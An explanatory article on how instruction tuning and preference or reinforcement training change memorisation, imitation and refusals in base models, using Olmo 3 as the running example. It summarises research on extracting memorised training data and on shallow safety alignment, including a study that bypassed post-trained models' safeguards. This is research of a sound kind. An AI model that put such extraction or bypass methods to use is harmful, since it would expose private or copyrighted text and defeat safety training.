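# What instruction tuning and post-training do to imitation and memorisation in base language models

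## What is a base model, and what does post-training add?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network only to predict what comes next in trillions of words from web pages, papers and computer code. The result is a base model. In post-training, they train this model further, on far less data, until it answers questions and follows instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have gone through both phases.

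A base model continues whatever text it is given. It can recite passages from its training data, reveal personal details that appeared there and write in the voice of a particular person. A post-trained model (also called an instruct, chat or aligned model) does these things much less. Post-training may have removed the memorised material and the ability to imitate from the network, or it may only have made the network less likely to use them. These two explanations have different consequences for copyright and privacy.

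### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

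A model can lower its loss by inferring who is writing, even though the loss has no term for authorship. A Victorian diarist, a teenager on a gaming forum and a police officer filing a report would each finish a sentence beginning "I went back to the" differently. The preceding paragraphs contain plenty of evidence about which of them is writing, such as spelling, vocabulary, opinions and what the writer bothers to explain. A model that uses this evidence assigns more probability to the right words throughout the rest of the document. Pretraining data comes from millions of writers, so these reductions in loss accumulate across the dataset.

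*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as able to play many characters because it predicts what each might say. A character with stable traits and style is called a persona. The paper also gives some evidence that the range of personas exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B on answers in the style of roles such as editor, jester and oracle, then computed the main dimensions along which the roles differ. These dimensions were nearly identical in the two versions. However, the instruct version had written the answers that the base model processed, so the result concerns how a base model represents such characters and does not establish how well it would write them.

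The same loss rewards memorising. A passage that occurs once in trillions of tokens barely affects the average loss, but a software licence or a famous speech may occur thousands of times, and storing it word for word is then the most efficient way to predict it. Developers therefore delete duplicates. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing duplicates from 38.7 billion web documents. Exact copies made up 67% of them, and 9.7 billion documents remained after two further passes for near-copies and repeated fragments. The team then deliberately repeated the web text that its quality classifier scored highest, so that it occurs up to seven times in the final mix.

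### The training stages, with Olmo 3 as the example

Most companies release only a finished model. For Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, the institute published the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every stage of training. The smaller Instruct model, which is meant for ordinary chat, went through the following stages.

| Stage | Amount of data | What lowers the loss or earns reward |
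|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Predicting the next token of web pages, papers and code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The same, on selected text, exercises and worked solutions |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | The same, with many long documents |
| SFT on reasoning ("Think") | 2,268,468 examples | Predicting an example answer and the reasoning before it |
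| SFT on direct answers ("Instruct") | 2,152,112 examples | Predicting an example answer |
| DPO | 259,922 pairs of answers | Favouring the better answer over the worse one |
| RLVR | 171,950 prompts | Answers that pass a check |

Web pages make up 76% of the pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. The team screened the PDFs for sensitive personal information and removed 4.9% of the documents in the pool at that stage.

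Midtraining blurs the line between the two phases. The task is still next-token prediction, so the result counts as a base model, but Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers and about 8 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning produced by other models. Roughly one midtraining token in seven therefore resembles an assistant's output, so comparisons between the Olmo 3 base model and its descendants probably understate what post-training would do to a model trained only on web text. The timing may also matter for memorisation. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so they concentrated their search for leaked test questions on midtraining and the long-context stage.

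Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Each example pairs a request with a good answer. InstructGPT, published by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, set the pattern. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked the model's outputs for a later stage of reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, most of the answers come from other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 for the reasoning examples, while GPT-4.1 replaced older answers in the Instruct set. SFT still trains the model to imitate text, but the text now comes from a few similar sources. The requests include 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 110,000 on safety. Another 290 prompts in the reasoning set are about the model's identity, and the team filtered out answers that mentioned other developers'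 models.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct model from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, because this raised its average score in a trial from 44.5 to 47.8. Comparing the Instruct checkpoint with the base model therefore shows the combined effect of the reasoning and Instruct datasets.

The next stage trains the model on people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and a second network, called a reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Further training then raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. For each answer in a pair, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the starting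 model. Training raises this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Olmo 3 uses DPO, mostly with preferences that don't come from humans. In many pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. In others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. In one experiment on the reasoning model, training on the contrast between better and worse answers helped even though imitating the better ones did harm. Ettinger and colleagues took a version with an average benchmark score of 70.3 and gave it more SFT on the preferred answers alone, and the score fell to 64.5. When they instead used DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones, the score rose to 72.9.

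In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has no text to copy. It writes eight answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A mathematical answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass tests, and answers to prompts with explicit constraints have to meet every constraint. For general chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1, so the reward is verifiable only in a loose sense. Ettinger and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they report no instability as a result.

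They released several models, called RL-Zero, that went straight from the base model to this last stage. These models help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares thirteen of the public 7-billion-weight checkpoints, six of them RL-Zero models, to find the stage at which answers to the same prompt become more alike.

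### The chat template and the masked loss

A model reads a conversation as one string of tokens, so software formats the messages with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each user or assistant turn begins and ends. The markers are usually special tokens that do not appear in ordinary text. In SFT, the model is trained on many examples in which a helpful reply follows the assistant marker, so the marker comes to make such a reply very probable. The Assistant is the persona that gives these replies by default. The model also learns to output the end-of-turn marker, and when it does, the software stops generating and waits for the user.

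Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the chat examples in midtraining should already contain special tokens. In a trial that included them, the resulting base model kept producing the tokens in its normal output. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. With the same template in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. The team kept the special tokens out of midtraining, so in Olmo 3 SFT gives them their meaning.

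Developers normally compute the SFT loss only on the assistant's tokens. The model still processes the user's message and uses it to predict the reply, but its predictions of the message itself do not count towards the loss. Developers do this because the finished product needs to answer users' questions, not write them. SFT therefore does not directly train the model to get better or worse at predicting what some other person would write next. That ability can still change as a side effect, because every prediction depends on the same weights.

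### One prompt, two models

Suppose someone gives a base model the opening of a personal blog post: "I promised I'd stop writing about the allotment. Then the fox came back." The model treats this as the start of a document and continues it with likely next tokens. Here, those are the words of a wry, probably British gardener with regular readers, who might describe a ruined row of beans and complain about the neighbours. A second run may continue the story differently. The model may also write past the end of the post, adding a date stamp and readers' comments, since blog pages contain those. If the post is real and many sites have copied it, the model may reproduce the blogger's actual next sentence.

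A post-trained model receives the same two sentences inside a user's turn, followed by the assistant marker. The most likely continuation is now a reply in which the Assistant praises the fox as a hook, offers to tighten the opening, or asks whether the writer would like a next paragraph. The model still generates one token at a time from a probability distribution, but the string and the weights are different, and the reply departs from the blogger's text from its first word.

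### Memorised text, suppression and erasure

Memorised text is training text that a model can reproduce word for word, or nearly so. Extraction means getting the model to output that text, by any means. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) counts only exact matches and distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. The continuation of a training document is *discoverably* memorised if the model produces it when given the document's true opening. A training text is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.

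Discoverable memorisation is a useful measure for researchers who have the training data and want to know how much of it a model has memorised. Extractable memorisation is closer to measuring the risk that an outsider could recover training data. Earlier studies that Nasr and colleagues review found that many models have discoverably memorised roughly 1% of their training data, when prompted with the opening 50 or so tokens of a passage.

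In their extraction tests, Nasr and colleagues count a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens agree with the training data. They chose this threshold by comparing recent news articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, they found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe. This strict rule produces few false positives, but it misses a passage that the model reproduces with one word changed.

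Both definitions describe what a model outputs, and output can change a lot while the stored information hardly changes. For example, if a model gives each correct token in a memorised 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, sampling reproduces the whole passage about 60% of the time. If post-training lowers each probability to 0.9, sampling reproduces it about once in 200 attempts. The correct token still ranks first at every step, so always choosing the top-ranked token would still reproduce the whole passage.

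This is suppression, in which an output becomes unlikely but the information behind it stays in the weights. In erasure, the information itself is gone, so neither prompting nor light retraining can bring it back. The distinction applies equally to a private address, a blogger's style or a persona other than the Assistant. One successful recovery proves that a text was only suppressed, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it was erased, because another method might work.

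The Olmo 3 recipe gives some reason to expect post-training to suppress memorised text rather than erase it. The two SFT datasets total less than 50 billion tokens, under 1% of pretraining. In DPO and RLVR, the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, is 1/300 of its pretraining peak. No stage has a loss that measures whether old training text remains in the network. Erasure is still possible, because networks do forget things when they train on new material. But Nasr and colleagues recovered some memorised training data that ChatGPT did not output in normal use, and concluded that the alignment methods of the time do not eliminate memorisation.

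## Why does post-training change how a model continues a text?

The objective used in RLHF may explain why memorised text can survive post-training. RLHF trains a model to give answers that earn more reward, and usually penalises it for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal distribution of answers still gives an unrewarded passage a small probability. DPO aims at the same distribution using a different method. SFT and much recent RLVR do not aim at it, so this explanation applies to only part of the post-training of a model such as Olmo 3.

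### The distribution that RLHF aims at

Let x be a prompt and y a complete answer to it. The starting model gives this answer the probability p_base(y|x), and the model in training gives it p_new(y|x). A reward function r(x,y) gives the answer a score. Training then looks for the p_new that maximises

average reward − β × KL(p_new ‖ p_base)

The average is over answers that the new model generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(p_new(y|x) / p_base(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the base model rarely gave. The positive number β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a high β keeps the new model close to the base model.

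Developers add the penalty because a reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained only to maximise the reward score may exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason and notes that the reference model in the penalty is often the SFT model. The derivation is the same for any starting model, so the examples below use a base model to keep the arithmetic simple.

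For a single prompt, the task is to choose one probability for each possible answer so that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p_new(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) − β × [log(p_new(y|x) / p_base(y|x)) + 1] + λ = 0

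Rearranging gives log p_new(y|x) = log p_base(y|x) + r(x,y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials of both sides produces the result:

p_new(y|x) = p_base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of p_base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the resulting distribution maximises the objective. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and that distribution, so it is highest when the two are identical.

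The formula multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior, exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence and the new model is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty makes training a revision of an existing distribution. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

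### A worked example: the first line of a book

Suppose someone gives a base model the first line of a well-known book. The model recites the passage with probability 0.60, writes other prose with probability 0.39, and gives an assistant-style reply with probability 0.01. The assistant-style reply gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0.

| Continuation | Base model | Reward | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
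|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the passage | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Writes other prose | 0.39 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Gives an assistant-style reply | 0.01 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.996 |

With β = 0.2, the reply's probability is multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, which turns 0.01 into 1.48. The other two keep their values, because exp(0) is 1. The three numbers now add up to 2.47, so dividing by this total gives recitation a probability of 0.60 / 2.47 = 0.24. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the probability of recitation falls to about 0.003, which is about ninety times lower than with β = 0.2.

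The same factor applies to recitation and other prose, so their ratio stays at 0.60 to 0.39. Recitations make up 61% of the outputs that are not assistant-style replies, both before and after training.

This objective therefore suppresses the passage without erasing it. A probability of 0.003 is low for a type of answer but extremely high for one exact sequence of words. A model that had lost the passage would have to produce every word by chance, so a network can match this target only if the passage is still in its weights. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a general version of the argument: if the starting model gives every output some probability, so does the optimal model. Ruling out an output completely would require a different target, such as the one Korbak and colleagues describe, which multiplies the probability of unwanted text by zero and keeps all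 other text in its original proportions.

A developer could also penalise recitation directly. If recitation scored −1 in the example and β were 0.1, it would become 22,000 times rarer relative to other prose, but its probability would stay above zero.

However, the formula does little to protect the passage. If a model with β = 0.1 lost the passage entirely but kept the relative probabilities of its other answers the same, its score on the objective would fall by only about 0.0003, compared with a reward of 1 for a good reply. Training on this objective doesn't push the model to forget the passage, but if the memory decayed for some other reason, the objective would do almost nothing to restore it.

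### How DPO and SFT compare

DPO uses the same optimum in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β × log(p_new(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Here p_ref is the starting model, normally the SFT model. Z(x) is very expensive to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but comparisons between two answers to the same prompt make it unnecessary. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The subtraction cancels Z(x). For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss becomes

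−log σ(β × log(p_new(w|x) / p_ref(w|x)) − β × log(p_new(l|x) / p_ref(l|x)))

In the book example with β = 0.1, the reply became about 100 times more likely and recitation about 221 times less likely, so the odds of the reply over recitation rose by a factor of about 22,000. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 10, and multiplying it by β gives the original reward difference of 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, DPO would ideally reach the same distribution if people preferred the reply to either alternative in 73% of comparisons.

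If people chose the reply every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so no finite gap would be optimal. Another problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers can therefore rise or fall together. When both fall, the probability goes to answers nobody compared, and the proportions in the table no longer hold.

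SFT fits the model to a new set of answers by minimising −log p_new(y|x), with no reward or penalty. Korbak and colleagues note that this also minimises a KL divergence, but from the training answers to the model, so the average is over the dataset's answers rather than the model's own. The base model does not appear in the loss. If every example followed a book's first line with an assistant-style reply, the optimum would give the reply a probability of 1 and recitation a probability of 0, whatever the base model did.

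The case for suppression in SFT therefore depends on how developers carry it out. They start from the base model's weights and stop long before the loss reaches its minimum. Few of the training examples concern any particular book, so training on them leaves most memorised passages intact.

### Why one kind of answer comes to dominate

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z(x):

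p_new(a|x) / p_new(b|x) = [p_base(a|x) / p_base(b|x)] × exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that, under common settings, the objective is maximised by a distribution with a single peak. By their account, even a perfect training algorithm would make a model's answers alike, though researchers often blame the algorithm for this.

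This happens partly because small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose the book example has two assistant-style replies, a plain one with a base probability of 0.008 and an unusual one with 0.002. The plain reply earns a reward of 1 and the unusual one 0.9. With β = 0.1, the ratio between their probabilities grows from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1. With β = 0.01, it reaches about 88,000 to 1, and GX-Chen and colleagues give a β of 0.001 as an example of a low setting. A slight preference among raters for familiar wording would be enough to create such a gap.

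Giving correct answers equal rewards does not make them equally likely. In RLVR, every correct answer to a mathematics problem typically earns the same score, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same as in the base model. If both replies earned 1, the plain one would remain four times as likely at any value of β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but it does not shift probability from common correct answers to rare ones.

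GX-Chen and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from the same equation. They raised the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that the target no longer favours the common ones. In the example, the unusual reply would need 0.14 more reward than the plain one at β = 0.1. Their method increased diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules, without lowering quality. This supports their view that the objective contributes to the collapse, but Karouzos and colleagues found that the loss of variety in real models also depends on the training data.

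*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse. This appears to be the opposite conclusion, but "collapse" has different meanings in the two papers. The penalty keeps every probability above zero. But with β = 0.001 in the book example, the probability of recitation would be below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and sampling answers to the same prompt could not distinguish that from erasure.

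### Where real training departs from the formula

Much recent RLVR drops the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice and say it allows less restricted updates. *DAPO* (2025), the report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. By 2026, large open reinforcement learning systems had converged on omitting the term, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Without it, the formula neither limits how far the probabilities can move nor determines how to divide probability among answers that share the highest reward.

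Many of these systems still limit the size of each update, though this doesn't cap the model's total distance from the base model. The algorithm compares each token's probability with its value in a recent snapshot of the model and stops rewarding increases beyond a set proportion, often 20%. As *DAPO* illustrates, a token with probability 0.01 can then rise to about 0.012 before the next snapshot. That snapshot includes the increase, so 22 such steps could take the token's probability past 0.5.

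Experiments give conflicting results on how much the penalty matters. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with a standard algorithm averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The paper infers that the model stays close to its starting point in both cases, but similar accuracy is weak evidence for that, because two models can solve the same problems in very different words. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, removing the penalty made errors increase during training when rewards were sparse. Those experiments trained models from scratch and measured the divergence from a recent snapshot, so a recipe can include a KL penalty and still not have the distribution derived above as its target.

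Even with the standard penalty, training may not reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often do little more than stopping training early, once the model has moved a certain distance. The derivation also chooses probabilities for each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts and may be unable to represent the optimal distribution.

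*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how large the resulting error can be in a toy setting. The experiment trained eight randomly generated base models by rewarding valid outputs. The trained models came to produce valid outputs almost every time, but the variety of their outputs fell towards zero, and the models moved further from the ideal target as training went on. Real training can destroy proportions that the formula preserves, including the ratio of recitation to other prose. The formula shows that suppression alone could explain why a model stops reciting a text, but only tests on actual models can establish whether the text is still stored in them.

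### Long passages

The discussion so far has treated recitation as a single outcome with a single probability. In the earlier 50-token example, a modest fall in each token's probability made a full recitation rare, because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking many samples can offset much of the resulting drop in the chance of seeing a full recitation.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of reciting all 50 tokens in one sample | Chance of at least one full recitation in 100 samples |
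|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | almost 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.9997 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one sample contains the passage and n is the number of samples. At a probability of 0.95 per token, a single sample would usually miss the passage, but at least one of a hundred would almost certainly contain it. At 0.90, it takes about 580 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

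*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this calculation to define memorisation, specifying both a number of samples and the required chance of success. The more common test runs once and always picks the top-ranked token, so it can underestimate how much memorised text users will see. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.45 at one position and a wrong one has 0.55, the common test always fails, while random sampling gets past that position in 45% of attempts.

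Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, observed an effect of length in real models. They used DPO to train models to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages over the originals. They then asked the models for stories and measured what share of short runs of words also occur in the Pile, a large public collection of text. In one instruction-tuned model, the share of matching eleven-word runs fell from 19.8% to 7.3%, while the share of matching five-word runs fell only from 98.5% to 98.2%.

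Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to depart from memorised text once it has written a long stretch of it. The product rule accounts for some of the difference without any such mechanism. If each token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the chance of completing a memorised run falls from 0.95 to 0.59 for five tokens and from 0.90 to 0.31 for eleven. The five-word figure also can't fall far, since almost any five ordinary words in a row will occur somewhere in so large a collection.

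### Changes at the first few tokens

The formula also predicts where in an answer the change will occur. Suppose the new model has already written the first few words of the memorised passage, and every continuation from there earns a reward of 0. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) is then the same for all of them and cancels out, so from that point on the new model's probabilities are identical to the base model's. The whole fall from 0.60 to 0.003 takes place in the opening words, where the text becomes either a reply or a piece of the book, and not through a fall to 0.95 or 0.90 at every token.

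Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar pattern in safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. They took 330 harmful requests with prewritten answers and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of base and post-trained Llama and Gemma models at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

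Qi and colleagues supplied base models with the opening words of a refusal. Without a supplied opening, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answer began with one of five refusal phrases, such as "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. The base model could already complete a refusal, so safety training mostly had to make it start one. The researchers also bypassed the safeguards of post-trained models and found that the models could still produce much of the content they normally refuse to give.

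Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write SFT examples put refusals at the beginning of an answer, not halfway through a harmful one. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. The RLHF objective would reward an answer that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, but the model almost never produces one to learn from, so training changes the later parts of answers less than it would if the objective were fully optimised.

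Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the updates. After the first words of a refusal, a base model already predicts the remaining words fairly well, so training on them changes the weights little. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of these remaining words are close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than an exact result.

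Different training can also change later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before it answers. Its predictions differ from those of the model without this training throughout the assessment, differ most near the decision, and then converge. These studies measured refusals, not recitation, so the claim that post-training changes only the opening of a response remains a prediction for memorised passages.

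## How much of the base model's word-by-word behaviour stays the same?

A base model and its post-trained version usually rank the same next token first when given the same text. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* using 1,000 requests. A post-trained model answered each request, choosing its top-ranked token at every step. For each token in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen.

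On average, the base model ranked the token chosen by the post-trained model first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar across three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights. Of the post-trained models, Llama 2 Chat had been through RLHF, while the other two had only had SFT.

### Which tokens change

When the tuned model chose a token outside the base model's top three, it was usually a word that sets the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" or "Here", or part of a refusal, such as "cannot" or "sorry". Words that carry facts mostly stayed the same. In one example, the base model gave its top rank to the answer, "Chihuahua", and to most of the details about the dog's size. It could write the answer by itself once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

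The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and towards the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in refusals, and Lin and colleagues extended it to ordinary answers.

However, this method makes the two models look more alike than they would to a user. The base model reads the Assistant's words at every step, and a model trained to infer who is writing will continue in the same voice. Without those words, it may repeat the question or make up new questions, as Lin and colleagues note. Small differences also add up over many tokens, as they do in a long recitation, so two models that write separately will soon produce different texts. The comparison also covers only answers the post-trained model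 wrote, so it can't show how much less often that model recites memorised passages.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same answers without any training, by putting three example conversations and a general instruction before each request to a base model. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. For these models, a prompt could therefore do much of what post-training does.

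### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) had already proposed an explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches the model which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough for post-training. The LIMA team fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent assistant style, and the resulting model followed instructions well.

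The hypothesis makes claims about knowledge and capabilities, and critics have mostly attacked the claim about capabilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared the LIMA examples with 1,000 examples from a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require several facts. The task examples gave much better results on both tasks. If the base model lacked only the right format, the two sets should have helped about equally.

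*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing only its final layer, which converts internal activity into token probabilities. In a model with 7 billion weights, changing only this layer reduced the toxicity score from 0.77 to 0 and the rate of harmful answers from 0.66 to 0. Accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rose only from 3.7% to 14.0%. The paper concludes that superficial changes are enough for safety but not for reasoning.

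These critics use different definitions of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common measure, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, given weights θ, ≥ δ }

Here δ is the target score. The program P has to contain everything it adds to the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough to reach high scores on many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches δ is an upper limit on it.

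For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such a program, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the best program that started from the pretrained weights reached 67.6%, while none that started from random weights scored above 1.1%. Most of the ability therefore came from pretraining. In the main experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints from before midtraining, so the instructions and worked solutions in that stage can't explain the result.

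Post-training mainly made these abilities easier to use. The 7-billion-weight base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version's score. Part of this gap may come from GSM8K training examples in the post-training data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the critics that different scores require different amounts of information, so a task can be superficial at 70% accuracy but not at 95%. They also found that changing only the final layer gives poor results for the length of program it needs, so failure with that method doesn't show that the ability is missing. Their reply answers the final-layer test well, but it also weakens the hypothesis, which is now only that a base model is easy to adapt. A model could meet that condition and still lose facts, voices or memorised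 text during post-training.

### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models are a harder test for the hypothesis, since reinforcement learning can multiply their scores on difficult problems. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with two versions trained by RLVR. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each trained model's predictions and the base model's at every position in the trained model's answers to competition mathematics problems. This divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions and runs from 0 to log 2.

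Under the DAPO recipe, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions, even though DAPO has no KL penalty. Under SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, it was close to zero at over 98%. SFT changed far more positions, and the changes were spread throughout the answer.

The team then swapped tokens between models to see whether the few changed positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. The base model wrote the answers, but the trained model chose the token wherever their predictions differed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer (3.9%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. With DAPO, replacing 280 tokens (7.8%) raised it from 8% to over 44%. When the base model instead chose 173 tokens (10%) in the DAPO model's answers, accuracy fell back to about 8%.

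Even at the positions that changed most, the DAPO model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already considered likely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that so few positions change because the training updates concentrate on tokens with low probability. Lyu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for refusals.

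These results partly support the hypothesis, because the base model can write most of a correct solution. They also weaken it, because the changes that matter are decisions about how to continue an argument, whereas those in Lin and colleagues' chat models were stylistic. The trained model determined which tokens to replace and what to replace them with, so the experiment shows that its extra ability is concentrated in a few places, not that the base model already had it.

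A small experiment suggests that SFT and reinforcement learning do different jobs. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a little SFT was enough to teach a 1-billion-weight Olmo 2 model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. According to the paper, larger models will probably need even less SFT, but the experiment did not include any.

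Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods by training the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions. They ran SFT twice on a larger model's solutions, once with long reasoning and once with shorter answers. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers.

| Measure | Base model | Reinforcement learning | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions |
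|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Average score, tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

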